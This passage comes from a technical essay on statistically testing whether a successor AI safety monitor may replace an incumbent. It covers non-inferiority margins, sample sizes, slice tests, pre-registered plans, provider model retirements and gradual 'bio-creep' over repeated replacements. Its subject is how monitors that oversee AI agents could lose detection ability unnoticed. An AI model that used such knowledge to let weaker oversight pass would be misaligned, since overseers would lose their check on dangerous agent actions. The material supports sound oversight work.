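Suppose the operator has set a 2-point margin for sensitivity. A fails, and more data would not change that, because even the favorable end of its interval is a loss of 9 points. B passes, and because its whole interval is above zero, the operator can also conclude that B is more sensitive than the incumbent. The FDA generally allows both conclusions from a single trial if the researchers set the margin in advance. It does not accept a margin that researchers pick to fit the results after failing to show an improvement.

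On false alarms, B passes as "non-inferior" with a 1-point margin but fails with a half-point margin. The interval for its difference from the incumbent is entirely above zero, so B can pass with the wider margin even though it raises more false alarms.

A margin in percentage points can also allow more errors than it seems to. When the false-alarm rate is 2%, a 1-point margin allows 50% more false alarms, which could overwhelm a review team. A 2-point drop in sensitivity means 20% more misses if the incumbent catches 90% of dangerous cases, but twice as many if it catches 98%. The FDA notes that in trials of outcomes such as death, ratios tend to be more stable than differences when the underlying rates change. An operator can likewise limit the relative increase in misses, for instance to 20%.

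### When the counts are small

The formula for the standard error is unreliable when few verdicts change. If a slice has 20 dangerous cases and the two monitors agree on all of them, b and g are both zero, so the standard error is zero too. The successor would then pass with any margin, even though the slice has only 20 cases.

A score method avoids this by calculating the standard error as if the true loss equalled the margin, so the standard error is never zero. Shan, Amei and Young (2015), in *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity*, compared a score test with exact tests, which calculate the probability of every possible table of results. For 20 patients with a disease, 20 without it and 5-point margins, the score test wrongly accepted a new diagnostic test 12.9% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The exact test they recommend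 did so 4.9% of the time.

When no verdict changes, the exact calculation is the same as the earlier one for a test with no lost catches. Ruling out a 2-point loss at the 2.5% level then takes at least 183 dangerous cases. With 50 cases and no changed verdicts, a successor can't pass if the margin is smaller than about 7 points.

The cases also have to be independent. Suppose the 500 dangerous cases were five variants each of 100 incidents, and a successor always gave all five variants of an incident the same verdict. The standard error would be √5 times as large, and the lower end of B's interval would fall from +3.6 points to about +0.6. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) presents a non-inferiority test for comparing two prediction models on clustered data like these.

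### How many dangerous cases the test needs

The power of a test is the chance that a successor that deserves to pass does pass. For a successor with the same true sensitivity as the incumbent, 80% power requires about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / M²

dangerous cases, where d is the discordance, the share of dangerous cases on which the two monitors differ. The 1.96 comes from the 2.5% chance of wrongly accepting a successor, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With a 2-point margin and 4% discordance, n is 7.85 × 0.04/0.0004, or 785.

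| Margin | 2% discordance | 4% discordance | 8% discordance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 points | 63 | 126 | 252 |
| 2 points | 393 | 785 | 1,570 |
| 1 point | 1,570 | 3,140 | 6,280 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases needed. If 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, a random sample would need nearly 8 million actions to contain 785 dangerous ones. With the 500 dangerous actions in the worked example, the test would have a power of only 61%.

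The number of cases needed depends just as much on the successor's true sensitivity. With a 2-point margin and 4% discordance, the test needs only 348 cases if the successor is truly 1 point better than the incumbent, but 3,132 if it is 1 point worse. Averaging several runs of each monitor also lowers the discordance by removing some run-to-run noise, and is much easier than finding additional dangerous cases.

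At 4% discordance, a set of 52 dangerous actions, the number Anthropic first had for its auto mode classifier, gives 80% power only if the margin is at least about 8 points. This figure is rough because the formula is unreliable for such small counts.

### Every test has to pass, at the full error level

The operator has to test sensitivity and false alarms together, because a monitor could pass a sensitivity test by flagging everything or a false-alarm test by flagging nothing.

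Yang and colleagues made their 18 tests of judge upgrades stricter because any one significant result would have counted as a finding. An operator who requires a successor to pass every test doesn't need this correction. If the successor's sensitivity has fallen by more than the margin, it has at most a 2.5% chance of passing the sensitivity test, and requiring it to pass other tests as well can't raise its chance of being installed above that. The same reasoning applies if its fault is false alarms or a loss in one slice.

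*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) sets out this argument for model updates. Statisticians call the procedure an intersection–union test, and it is valid even if results in different slices are correlated.

Shan and colleagues use a looser rule that an operator should avoid. They multiply the error levels of the two tests, so for an overall level of 5%, each test can have a level of √0.05, or about 22%. This keeps the overall level at 5% only if the successor is unacceptable on both measures. A successor whose detection has fallen too far but which rarely raises false alarms would pass about 22% of the time.

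Adding tests does not increase the risk of accepting a bad successor, but it makes a good one more likely to fail. If each of ten slices has 80% power and the results are independent, a successor that is as good as the incumbent everywhere passes all ten only 11% of the time. Raising the chance of passing all ten to 80% would take about 1,580 dangerous cases per slice with a 2-point margin and 4% discordance. Most operators will have to use fewer slices or a wider margin for each slice, even though slices are the best protection against lost catches that cluster in one kind of harm.

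### "No harm detected"

A rule that accepts the successor unless an ordinary significance test finds a significant fall in detection gets easier to pass as the test set gets smaller, as does the ban on lost catches. Suppose an operator short of dangerous cases used this rule and had only a random 40 of the 500 cases on which to test Successor A. Since A has no gained catches, an exact McNemar test would find a significant fall at the usual 5% level only if A lost at least six. About two times in three, A would lose five or fewer, and the operator would install a monitor that misses 12 more of every 100 dangerous cases. A non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin would never accept A on 40 cases, because even a result with no lost catches wouldn't rule out a fall of more than 2 points.

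In a similar example from Zhang and colleagues, an update has a true loss of 0.20 on a score, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. The "no harm detected" rule releases this update 56% of the time, compared with 0.08% for the non-inferiority rule.

They also simulated updates with 1, 8 or 32 slices, each with 512 test examples. The tolerance was 0.02. In one slice the update had a true loss of 0.022, slightly too much, and in all the others it was an improvement. The table shows how often each rule released the harmful update in 20,000 trials:

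| Rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Measured loss is within the tolerance | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No harm detected | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Exact non-inferiority test in every slice | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The target for the last rule was 5%. The "no harm detected" rule did worse with more slices because it used the usual correction for multiple tests, which makes good updates less likely to be wrongly rejected but also makes a harmful slice harder to detect. The harm in this simulation was only 0.002 past the tolerance, so the 99.7% doesn't mean that the rule would let through a disastrous update nearly every time. The earlier example is more worrying because the loss there was four times the tolerance.

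### Testing several candidates

An operator who tests several candidates and will install any that passes needs to divide the error level by the number of candidates. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. Testing each at the 5% level and releasing any that passed led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the level by 100 reduced this to 3.0%.

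Two other approaches avoid dividing the 2.5% level between the candidates. The operator can choose one candidate using separate data and test only that one, or can fix an order in advance, test each candidate at the full level and stop at the first failure. If the operator tested A first in the worked example, A would fail and B would never be tested. Dividing the level is safer, and B still passes easily, with the lower end of its interval at +3.2 points.

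A successor can pass a valid procedure and still be unacceptable. Suppose nine out of ten candidates have a loss equal to the margin and pass 2.5% of the time, while the tenth is good and passes 80% of the time. About 22% of the candidates that pass will be unacceptable. The operator can reduce this share by screening candidates on the tuning set first, so that better ones enter the test.

### When the test has too little data to pass anything

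Zhang and colleagues also tried their procedure on real models, small neural networks that recognize handwritten digits. Each of the ten digits was a slice with a tolerance of 3 points. All the candidates failed in all five runs, so the procedure kept the incumbent. In a second round, all the candidates failed too, even though they were more accurate on average than the incumbent.

The reason was that each digit had only 35 to 37 test cases. Zhang and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality, which is very cautious because it assumes only that scores lie within a known range. With 36 cases, the lower limit is about 41 points below the measured change, so a candidate would have needed to improve by about 38 points on every digit to pass. An exact test would have been less demanding, but even with no changed verdicts in 36 cases, it would not have ruled out a 3-point loss.

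A failed test can mean that the successor is worse or that the operator has too few cases, and the confidence interval usually shows which. Successor A's interval lies entirely beyond the 2-point margin, which indicates that its detection rate is more than 2 points lower than the incumbent's. An interval from −6 to +5 points would leave both explanations possible, and the operator should then collect more dangerous cases if the incumbent's provider allows enough time.

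### AI as the second reader in breast screening

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used a non-inferiority test in a similar case, where AI took over part of a safety check. In England's breast screening program, two people read every mammogram. Further readers arbitrate if the two disagree or, at some centers, if either wants to recall the woman for more tests. The researchers replaced the second reader with an AI system from Google, using past mammograms from 45,602 women, 723 of whom had a cancer found by screening or later follow-up. Pairs of readers then arbitrated as they would in a clinic.

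The margin was 5 percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy women who aren't recalled). After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% with two human readers, a difference of +1.2 points (95% interval −0.7 to +3.2). Specificity was 0.3 points higher with AI (0.0 to 0.6), so AI passed both tests. Sensitivity was low in both arms because the count included cancers found up to 39 months later.

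The 5-point margin was generous. It would have allowed the loss of about 36 of the 347 cancers that the human readers caught. For specificity, it would have allowed needless recalls to rise from 3.5% to 8.5% of healthy women. Warren and colleagues used the same margin as earlier studies, and acknowledge that with so many healthy women they could have set a smaller one for specificity. The result would also have passed with a 1-point margin on both measures.

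The subgroup results were less reassuring. Of the 29 subgroups, 25 had fewer than 300 cancers, too few to estimate sensitivity accurately. Siemens machines had produced only 0.9% of the AI system's training images, and on images from those machines sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower with AI. But that subgroup had just 35 cancers, and the interval ran from −14.3 to 0.

The study also shows why an operator should test a monitor together with the people who act on its flags: a successor's extra catches help little if reviewers dismiss them. Before arbitration, sensitivity was almost 10 percentage points higher with AI than with two human readers. Most of that gain disappeared because the arbitrators overruled the AI system on 93 cancers it had flagged. They often had good reason to doubt it, since the system had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 such cases with a known location.

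### Who justifies the margin

The obvious objection to a margin is that it permits a known loss. With a 2-point margin, an operator accepts that the new monitor may miss up to 10 more dangers in every 500, and someone has to explain why 10 is acceptable. EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, made a related complaint about M2 in its comments on the FDA's 2010 draft. It called the choice of M2 subjective and probably often not well understood, and asked the FDA to require only M1. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that the final version gave no new definition. An operator can't use M1 alone, because a monitor's M1 is its entire sensitivity.

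Setting the margin to zero doesn't solve the problem. The successor would then have to prove that it is better than the incumbent, and an equally good one would pass only 2.5% of the time. Nor is the margin the loss that an operator should expect. With 785 dangerous cases, 4% discordance and a 2-point margin, a successor's chance of passing depends on its true change in sensitivity:

| True change in sensitivity | Chance of passing |
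|---|---:|
| 1 point better | 99% |
| No change | 80% |
| 1 point worse | 29% |
| 2 points worse | 2.5% |

The operator still has to justify the 2-point margin, and the best way is to convert it into a number of missed incidents. If a million actions include 100 dangerous ones, a 2-point loss means two more misses per million actions. The people who would have to deal with those incidents should decide whether that is tolerable, and do so before anyone sees the results. The EMA similarly recommends consulting experts or patient representatives, and looking at which differences earlier trials treated as irrelevant. The FDA says the margin should generally be tighter when a treatment failure is irreversible. By the same logic, a monitor needs a smaller margin for deleted backups than for deleted files that the user can restore. Each margin should also be smaller than the loss the operator could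 tolerate from a single replacement, since losses can add up over successive replacements.

The size of the test set often determines the margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make decisions, uses a 2-point margin for accuracy, which is also the smallest that its paired data can support. It advises a smaller margin where a wrong action is much worse than a review, as is normally true of a safety monitor. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a test of whether an LLM can replace one human annotator, adapts the margin to each dataset. This makes sense when measuring agreement between annotators, because replacing one of three matters more than replacing one of ten, but a margin for missed dangers has to depend on the harm they could cause.

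The EMA's draft warns against choosing an "arbitrary achievable margin" when a trial of feasible size can't rule out a meaningful loss. Researchers should instead acknowledge that they can't demonstrate what they set out to. An operator with 52 dangerous cases who could accept a loss of 2 points but not 8 has the same problem, and should record the test as inconclusive rather than raise the margin to 8.

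## Combining the tests into one acceptance rule

An acceptance rule needs a third outcome besides accept and reject, because the operator still has to decide what to do with the successor when a test is inconclusive. The rule also needs several tests, since none of the four candidate rules is enough on its own.

Some published release procedures for other language-model systems combine checks. *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (2026) describes one for models that help investigate fraud and money laundering. LLM judges score the models' output, and a new judge can be used only if it is stable, agrees with human labels and is non-inferior to the incumbent on high-risk slices. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) covers systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Under its procedure, certain failures, such as a leaked secret, block the release regardless of the other scores.

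### The rule, in order

The proposed rule below combines such parts for safety monitors. Its numbers suit the worked example, and other operators would need their own.

1. Must-catch list: the successor judges each listed case ten times. After any miss, a person reads the case and runs it 20 more times. The successor fails if it misses the case more than once in those 20 runs.
2. Sensitivity: the 95% confidence interval rules out a loss of 2 percentage points overall and of 5 points in each slice. Here there are two slices, destructive commands and data leaks, with 250 dangerous cases each.
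3. False alarms: the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate lies below 3%. This suits a review team that can read 900 flags a day from an agent that takes 30,000 actions.

A successor has to pass all three steps, so their order doesn't affect which successors are accepted. Running a list of 30 cases before the full test set saves work, because the list takes 300 calls and the full set takes 10,000.

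Raw agreement has no pass mark in this rule. The operator uses it only to choose which cases from live traffic people should label.

A successor that passes the three steps may take over, but passing doesn't mean that it should. If several monitors pass, or the incumbent can stay, the operator can then choose the one with the lowest weighted cost on live traffic.

### What to write down before the run

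Before running the successor on the test set, the operator should record:

- the exact model version, prompt, threshold and settings, and how the system treats unreadable answers
- the policy, test cases, reference labels and slices, and the number of runs per case
- the must-catch list and its rerun limit
- the margins, the false-alarm ceiling and the confidence level
- how many candidates and retests the operator will allow
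- who decides inconclusive cases, and what happens if the incumbent's model retires first

The successor may not support the settings used with the incumbent. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's API rejects any request that sets a temperature, and Google deprecated the same setting in July. An operator who ran the incumbent at temperature 0 may have to leave the temperature unset when measuring how often the successor's repeated runs disagree.

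*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) likewise recommends setting in advance how closely an LLM judge must match human labels, and checking again whenever the provider updates the model. It advises against using such a judge to give final certification for a high-stakes decision. People should supply the reference labels, at least for the must-catch list.

It helps to be able to prove that the plan was written before the run. For *BRIDGE*, an October 2026 study of model updates, Dwi Sunaryono computed a cryptographic hash of each plan before the run. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone edits the file. Sunaryono kept the hashes in the project's own records, so readers have to trust the recorded times. An operator can avoid this by emailing the hash to someone outside the team.

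### The two successors and the incumbent itself

A sensible rule should accept the incumbent as a replacement for itself. Suppose the operator runs the unchanged incumbent a second time and, as before, the two runs differ on ten dangerous cases, five in each direction. Suppose they also differ on 40 harmless cases, 20 in each direction. The table compares the four single criteria with the combined rule. The cost row gives net benefit in catches per million actions, assuming that 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous and a miss is as bad as 2,000 false alarms.

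| | Successor A | Successor B | Incumbent, run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 99.0% | 97.0% | 99.5% (highest) |
| No lost catches | Fails, 60 lost | Fails, 5 lost | Fails, 5 lost |
| Weighted cost, as net benefit | 70.1 | 82.8 (best) | 80.0 |
| Non-inferior sensitivity alone | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Combined rule, step 1: must-catch list | Very likely fails | Depends on the 5 lost catches | Passes if it catches every listed case reliably |
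| Step 2: lower limit for change in sensitivity | −14.8 points, fails | +3.6 points, passes | −1.2 points, passes |
| Step 3: upper limit for false-alarm rate | 1.83%, passes | 2.95%, passes | 2.28%, passes |
| Result | Reject | Accept if it passes step 1 | Accept if it passes step 1 |

B also passes in both slices, no matter how its changed verdicts are divided between them. Even if all five lost catches were data leaks, five losses in 250 cases would put the true rate of lost catches below 4.6%, within the 5-point margin. The same is true of the incumbent's second run.

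So if none of B's five lost catches is on the must-catch list, and B catches the listed cases reliably, the operator can install it. If one is on the list, the outcome depends on the 20 reruns of that case. A monitor that misses the case 20% of the time will fail this check about 93% of the time, and one that misses it 1% of the time will fail less than 2% of the time. If B fails, the operator has to reject it as it stands, even though it catches 30 more dangerous cases than the incumbent.

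If the list were 30 cases drawn at random from the incumbent's 450 catches, it would have a 29% chance of including at least one of B's five lost catches and about a 99% chance of including at least one of A's 60. A real list isn't random, so these figures are only a rough guide.

B can often be repaired, for example by adding a fixed rule outside the model that blocks the missed command and its obvious variants. The rule can only add flags, so B's sensitivity results still hold and the operator needs to recheck only the false alarms and the must-catch list. Rewriting the prompt may change any verdict, so it creates a new candidate that has to go through all three steps.

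The current model may also fail the first step, because the list can include incidents it missed. The monitor then has a known weakness, which the operator should fix without waiting for a replacement model.

B narrowly passes the false-alarm test. If the team could read only 600 flags a day, the ceiling would be about 2%, and B would fail. The operator could then raise B's threshold and test that version as a new candidate.

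### What goes to people

The successor fails the sensitivity test outright only if its whole confidence interval lies beyond the margin. If the interval includes the margin, human reviewers decide. The same rule applies to false alarms. *AGO AI Quality Gate* also has a "not evaluable" result for cases without measurements, so missing data never counts as a pass. Every result except "promote" goes to human reviewers with the reasons attached.

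For a monitor, the reviewers should read every lost catch and look for a pattern, such as one method of smuggling out data. They should check the reference labels of both the lost and the gained catches, since a few wrong labels can move an interval across the margin. They should also find out which slice was too small and whether anyone can collect more cases before the incumbent's model is retired. They can then ask for more data, approve the successor for low-risk traffic only, or keep the incumbent, but they shouldn't be able to change the margin.

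Borderline successors will take up most of their time. With 785 dangerous cases, verdicts that differ on 4% of them and a 2-point margin, the sensitivity test alone gives roughly these results:

| True change in sensitivity | Accept | Send to people | Reject |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No change | 80% | 20% | under 0.1% |
| 1 point worse | 29% | 71% | under 0.1% |
| 2 points worse | 2.5% | 95% | 2.5% |
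| 4 points worse | under 0.1% | 20% | 80% |

The 2.5% limit on wrong acceptances applies only to those made automatically. If the reviewers approved every successor sent to them, one that was 2 points worse would be accepted 97.5% of the time. Reviewers should therefore reject a successor unless they have evidence in its favor beyond the test results.

### How each added test lowers the chance of passing

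Suppose a sound successor passes each required test 95% of the time, and the results are independent. Its chance of passing every test is 77% with five tests, 60% with ten and 36% with twenty. To have a 90% chance of passing all ten, it would have to pass each one about 99% of the time.

A monitor tends to pass or fail tests together when they share cases or depend on the same behavior, so its chance of passing all of them is often higher than it would be if the tests were independent. For ten tests with a 5% failure rate each, that chance can't be lower than 50%, because the chance of failing at least one test is at most the sum of the ten failure rates.

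In the worked example, a sound successor's chance of passing depends more on the number of dangerous cases than on the number of tests. At 4% discordance, a successor that is exactly as sensitive as the incumbent passes the overall sensitivity test only 61% of the time, but it passes each slice test about 98% of the time because the slice margin is wider. Dropping the slice tests would therefore allow almost no additional sound successors to pass.

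With ten small slices, the balance would be different. An operator who can't collect enough dangerous cases for a slice should leave it out of the formal tests and have people read the cases in it that the old model caught and the new one missed.

### Choosing among candidates

Operators usually consider more than one successor. For example, three models, four prompts and five thresholds make 60 combinations. Operators can't fairly evaluate the winning combination on the same data they used to choose it.

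A separate tuning set solves this problem but splits a scarce supply of dangerous cases. *BRIDGE* uses all the labeled data for both jobs through a method called cross-fitting:

1. Divide the labeled cases into three parts, each with 600 cases in the standard setup.
2. Choose the best candidate on two of the parts, then compare its verdicts with the current model's on the third. Do this three times, so that each part serves once as the judge.
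3. Pool the three comparisons, resample them 20,000 times, and find the gain that 95% of the resamples exceed.
4. Accept the update only if this lower bound is above a margin of 0.005, or half a percentage point. Then choose again using all the cases, and deploy that choice.

Sunaryono compared this procedure with accepting any update that scores higher on the data used to choose it. A "false improvement" was an accepted update that did no better than the current model on cases kept out of the whole process. On 11 new datasets, false improvements fell from 19.1% of accepted updates to 1.1%.

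However, *BRIDGE* accepted only 24.9 updates per 100 decisions that really gained more than the margin, while the simple rule accepted 59.5. Setting aside part of the data as an ordinary test set gave similar protection, with false-improvement rates of 1.3% and 3.2% for two ways of dividing the data, but accepted only 13.4 and 16.2 such updates.

Cross-fitting may reduce false improvements less than the lower bound does. On the same 11 datasets, the rate of false improvements fell to 7.0% with the lower bound alone and to 10.8% with cross-fitting alone. Using the bound and the margin but choosing and judging candidates on the same data gave 2.7%, which was not significantly different from the full procedure's 1.1%. Cross-fitting seems to matter more when there are many candidates. On another 11 datasets with 11,249 candidates, the rate was 9.2% without cross-fitting and 3.4% with it.

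All these tests used models for tabular data, so nobody should expect the same percentages for LLM judges. An operator would also have to change the criterion, because *BRIDGE* requires a gain, while a successor monitor only has to be shown not to lose too much. Its lower bound therefore has to be above −2 points instead of above +0.5. Cross-fitting also works only if a program can repeat the whole choice on each pair of parts. That isn't possible if someone wrote the prompt after reading all the dangerous cases, because they can't forget the third that should have been held out.

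A model that is a real improvement can still flag more cases than reviewers can handle. In Sunaryono's clinical tests, none of the 1,199 updates accepted for their net benefit was a false improvement, but on average they raised the number of flagged patients from 98 to 386 per 1,000. The separate ceiling on false alarms guards against this.

Repairing a successor and testing it again is also a way of choosing among candidates. If an operator keeps adjusting the prompt until the successor passes, the test set becomes a tuning set. The plan could allow two attempts, each with half of the 2.5% error level, much as an operator would divide the level among candidates in a search like the one Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated. Using new dangerous cases for the second attempt would be better still.

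### When the incumbent has to go

*BRIDGE* keeps the current model whenever an update fails. An operator who rents the incumbent's model may not be able to. In 2026, notice periods ranged from six months to none, according to the published terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, AWS's *Model lifecycle*, which covers Amazon's Bedrock service, and Google's record of changes to its Gemini models:

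| Provider | Notice for production models | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months, or 3 for specialized variants | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Requests fail |
| Microsoft Foundry | Date usually set at launch, 18 months ahead; reminder at least 60 days before | Automatic upgrade or shutdown, as the customer chose |
| AWS, models launched since September 7, 2026 | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | Requests fail |
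| Google, Gemini API | Varies: none for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 15 weeks for Gemini 2.0 Flash | Requests go to another model or fail |

Even under these terms, model changes can surprise users. OpenAI announced on October 14, 2026 that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on January 14, 2027. Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on October 8, eight weeks after releasing 3.7 Flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, shows that users of Gemini 2.5 Pro had 29 days before their requests went to another model, and that users of Gemini 4 Argon have 14. On Google Cloud, a retired model becomes inaccessible instead.

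An automatic upgrade keeps a monitor running, but on a new model that may never have passed a test. The operator would at least notice a shutdown, provided that the agent's actions stop when the monitor doesn't respond.

Few operators could collect enough dangerous cases after the notice arrives. An agent that takes 30,000 actions a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is dangerous, produces about 180 dangerous actions in 60 days. Collecting the 785 cases in the earlier calculation would take nearly nine months, even if the operator found every dangerous action. Operators therefore have to start collecting while they still expect to keep the incumbent model.

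Sometimes an operator can keep access to the old model for longer. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which applies to older models, the final three months or more of access may cost extra, at a price the model's developer sets. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own platform on November 30, 2026, but most Bedrock regions will keep it until April 8, 2027. This helps only existing Bedrock customers, because new ones can't start using a model after its retirement notice, and existing ones may lose access if they don't use it for 15 days. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity after a shutdown, while Microsoft grants no extensions. An operator that runs both monitors during the extra months would still catch what the old one catches.

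The operator can also use an open-weight model, which it can keep for as long as the hardware runs. This requires staff time and computing power, and the model has to pass the same three steps.

If no candidate passes before the incumbent is gone, the operator has to choose between a candidate that failed and no monitor. Successor A fails the rule because it catches 78% of dangerous cases instead of 90%, but without a monitor none would be caught. Installing A is therefore better than installing nothing, unless its false alarms do more harm than its catches prevent. Before installing A, the operator can try lowering its threshold and adding fixed rules for the must-catch cases.

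The agent should then get less freedom. If many of A's lost catches are commands that delete remote files, the operator can withdraw the agent's permission to delete them or require a person's approval. Approval takes time, and it gives little protection if people approve requests as readily as Anthropic's paid testers did. Stopping the agent until a better monitor is available delays the most work, but it may be the right choice for actions that could cause irreversible harm.

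If a provider redirects requests to a new model without notice, that model is in service before the operator can test it. The operator must restrict the agent first, then test the new model against the old model's saved verdicts.

The remaining risk should be accepted by the person who is accountable for any damage and has the authority to stop the agent. The team that chose the successor shouldn't make this decision, because it has an interest in seeing its choice installed. For A, the accountable person would be accepting 9 to 15 more missed dangerous actions per million actions, if 100 of those million are dangerous. The approval should also have an expiry date, after which the agent loses its riskiest permissions unless a successor has passed.

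## Repeated replacements and the watch after the switch

The three-step rule covers a single replacement, but a monitor that stays in service for years will go through many. If ten successors in a row each lose 2 percentage points of sensitivity, the monitor goes from catching 90% of dangerous cases to catching 70%, so it misses three times as many as it did at the start. Yet each successor may pass if the operator compares it only with its predecessor.

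### How small losses add up

How easily this happens depends on the margin. In a test with 785 dangerous cases and 4% discordance, a successor that is 2 points worse passes about 99% of the time if the margin is 5 points. If the tests are independent, ten such successors in a row all pass about 89% of the time. With the 2-point margin from the worked example, each would pass only 2.5% of the time, so the decline would be much slower. It would still be possible, because a successor that is 1 point worse passes 29% of the time. An operator who kept testing such candidates until one passed would need three or four attempts on average.

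Medical statisticians call this kind of decline bio-creep. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) describes how it arises with drugs. One trial shows that drug A is better than a placebo, a later trial that drug B is not much worse than A, and another that drug C is not much worse than B. If the margins were too wide, C may be less effective than the placebo. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (2014), an observational study of registered and published trials, concluded that the margins researchers choose do not prevent treatment effects from declining on average.

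### Comparing with the latest model or with the original

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) appears to be the first formal treatment of bio-creep in software updates. It studies policies that automatically approve new versions of a diagnostic program. It starts from an "acceptability graph", in which each model is a point and an arrow from one model to another means that the second is an acceptable replacement for the first. To be acceptable, the new model has to be within a fixed margin of the old one on every measure and better on at least one. If the measures are sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, with 5-point margins, the graph for the worked example has an arrow from the incumbent to Successor B but not to Successor A.

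Two acceptable updates in a row can produce an unacceptable model. Suppose one update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and false alarms by 1.25 points, and the next raises sensitivity by 1.25 points and false alarms by 2.5 points. Each is acceptable, but together they make the monitor 1.25 points worse on both measures.

Feng and colleagues simulated a developer whose proposals follow this pattern, and another whose proposals improve for a while, then alternately decline and recover. The table shows the sensitivity of the approved model at the end, averaged over 50 runs:

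| Approval policy | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keep the original model | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved model | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original model | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with all approved models, limiting the number of bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| Compare with all approved models, limiting the ratio of bad approvals to improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% |

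Comparing each new model only with its predecessor let sensitivity fall by 7 points in the first simulation. Comparing only with the original model prevented that, but did badly in the second simulation because, once the models had improved, a new one could be much worse than its predecessor and still be better than the original.

The last two policies avoid both problems by requiring a candidate to be acceptable compared with every model approved so far. They test it against the oldest model first and stop at the first failure. Each policy also limits an error rate over a sliding window of 15 time steps.

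One error rate is the expected number of bad approvals in the window. Every candidate uses up part of a fixed error budget, and that part becomes available again when the candidate's tests leave the window. The other error rate divides the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of new benchmarks, which are approved models that have proved better than the previous benchmark. A developer who proves improvements therefore gets a larger budget. Dividing by the number of approvals instead would let a developer inflate the budget by switching back and forth between two nearly equal models.

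This protection delays good updates. When every proposal was 4 points better than the model in use, average sensitivity over the run was 75% to 76% with the two error-limiting policies and 77% when comparing only with the latest model. Approving everything gave 79%, but offers no protection against bad proposals. According to Feng and colleagues, the two error-limiting policies can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates. They suggest a thorough expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between, as a possible solution.

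Their guarantees assume that the data stay much the same. In one simulation, the proposals were worse on average but looked better at certain times. The policy that limits the number of bad approvals ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for keeping the original model.

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, deals with this by letting the system decline to answer for a fixed penalty. The method combines approval strategies ranging from cautious to optimistic and gives more weight to those that have worked so far. If the data change gradually enough, the average loss stays below that penalty plus a margin.

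For a safety monitor, declining would mean sending a case to a person. But the method needs a fresh labeled random sample at every step, and such a sample would contain almost no dangerous cases. It also limits only the average loss, as Balachandran's guarantee does.

### Change control plans

Medical regulators now let manufacturers get a series of updates approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The current US guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). The manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will develop and test them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make each change that follows it without a new application. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) lists among the plan's contents real-world monitoring and rollback criteria, and checks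 that a change does not harm aspects of performance it was not meant to affect.

IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from an international forum of medical device regulators, recommends testing changes individually and, where applicable, together. The acceptance criteria should be quantitative, and the manufacturer must not install a change that fails them. Changing the plan usually requires a new authorization. A monitor's operator could likewise require outside approval for any change to the margins.

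The FDA's approach includes a fixed reference. Some devices reach the US market through a 510(k), an application that compares a new device with one already on sale. According to RAPS (2024), an association for regulatory professionals, the FDA's December 2024 text required manufacturers to compare the new device with the version cleared before any changes under the plan. This prevents each small change from becoming the starting point for the next. StarFish Medical, which designs medical devices, describes a similar comparison with the original model under the current text.

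Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, tested a system that compares each update with both a fixed reference and the last release. In a trial on brain-tumor scans, the reference model scored 0.726 and the lowest acceptable score was 0.676. The seventh update scored 0.742. The next five scored between 0.698 and 0.723, and AEGIS rejected all of them because they scored below the last release.

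The fixed limit alone would have allowed all five, leaving the score 4.4 points below the best release's. But the check against the last release had no margin, so if a release scored high partly by luck, the check could block equally good successors indefinitely.

### Limiting the total loss

An operator can limit bio-creep by comparing every successor with the original monitor. In the chain of ten, the third successor is 6 points worse than the original, so it would have at most a 2.5% chance of passing a direct comparison with a 5-point margin. The original monitor's saved verdicts on the anchor cases are enough for this comparison, even after its model is gone. *A victim of its own progress* (2026), an article on migraine drugs, similarly recommends basing margins at least partly on the original placebo-controlled trials.

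The reference has to move up when monitors improve. If the operator installs Successor B, which has a sensitivity of 96%, but keeps the original 90% as the reference, a 2-point margin would let a later monitor fall to 88%. B should become the new reference because the whole confidence interval for its improvement is above zero. A higher score alone wouldn't justify the change, since it may be due to chance.

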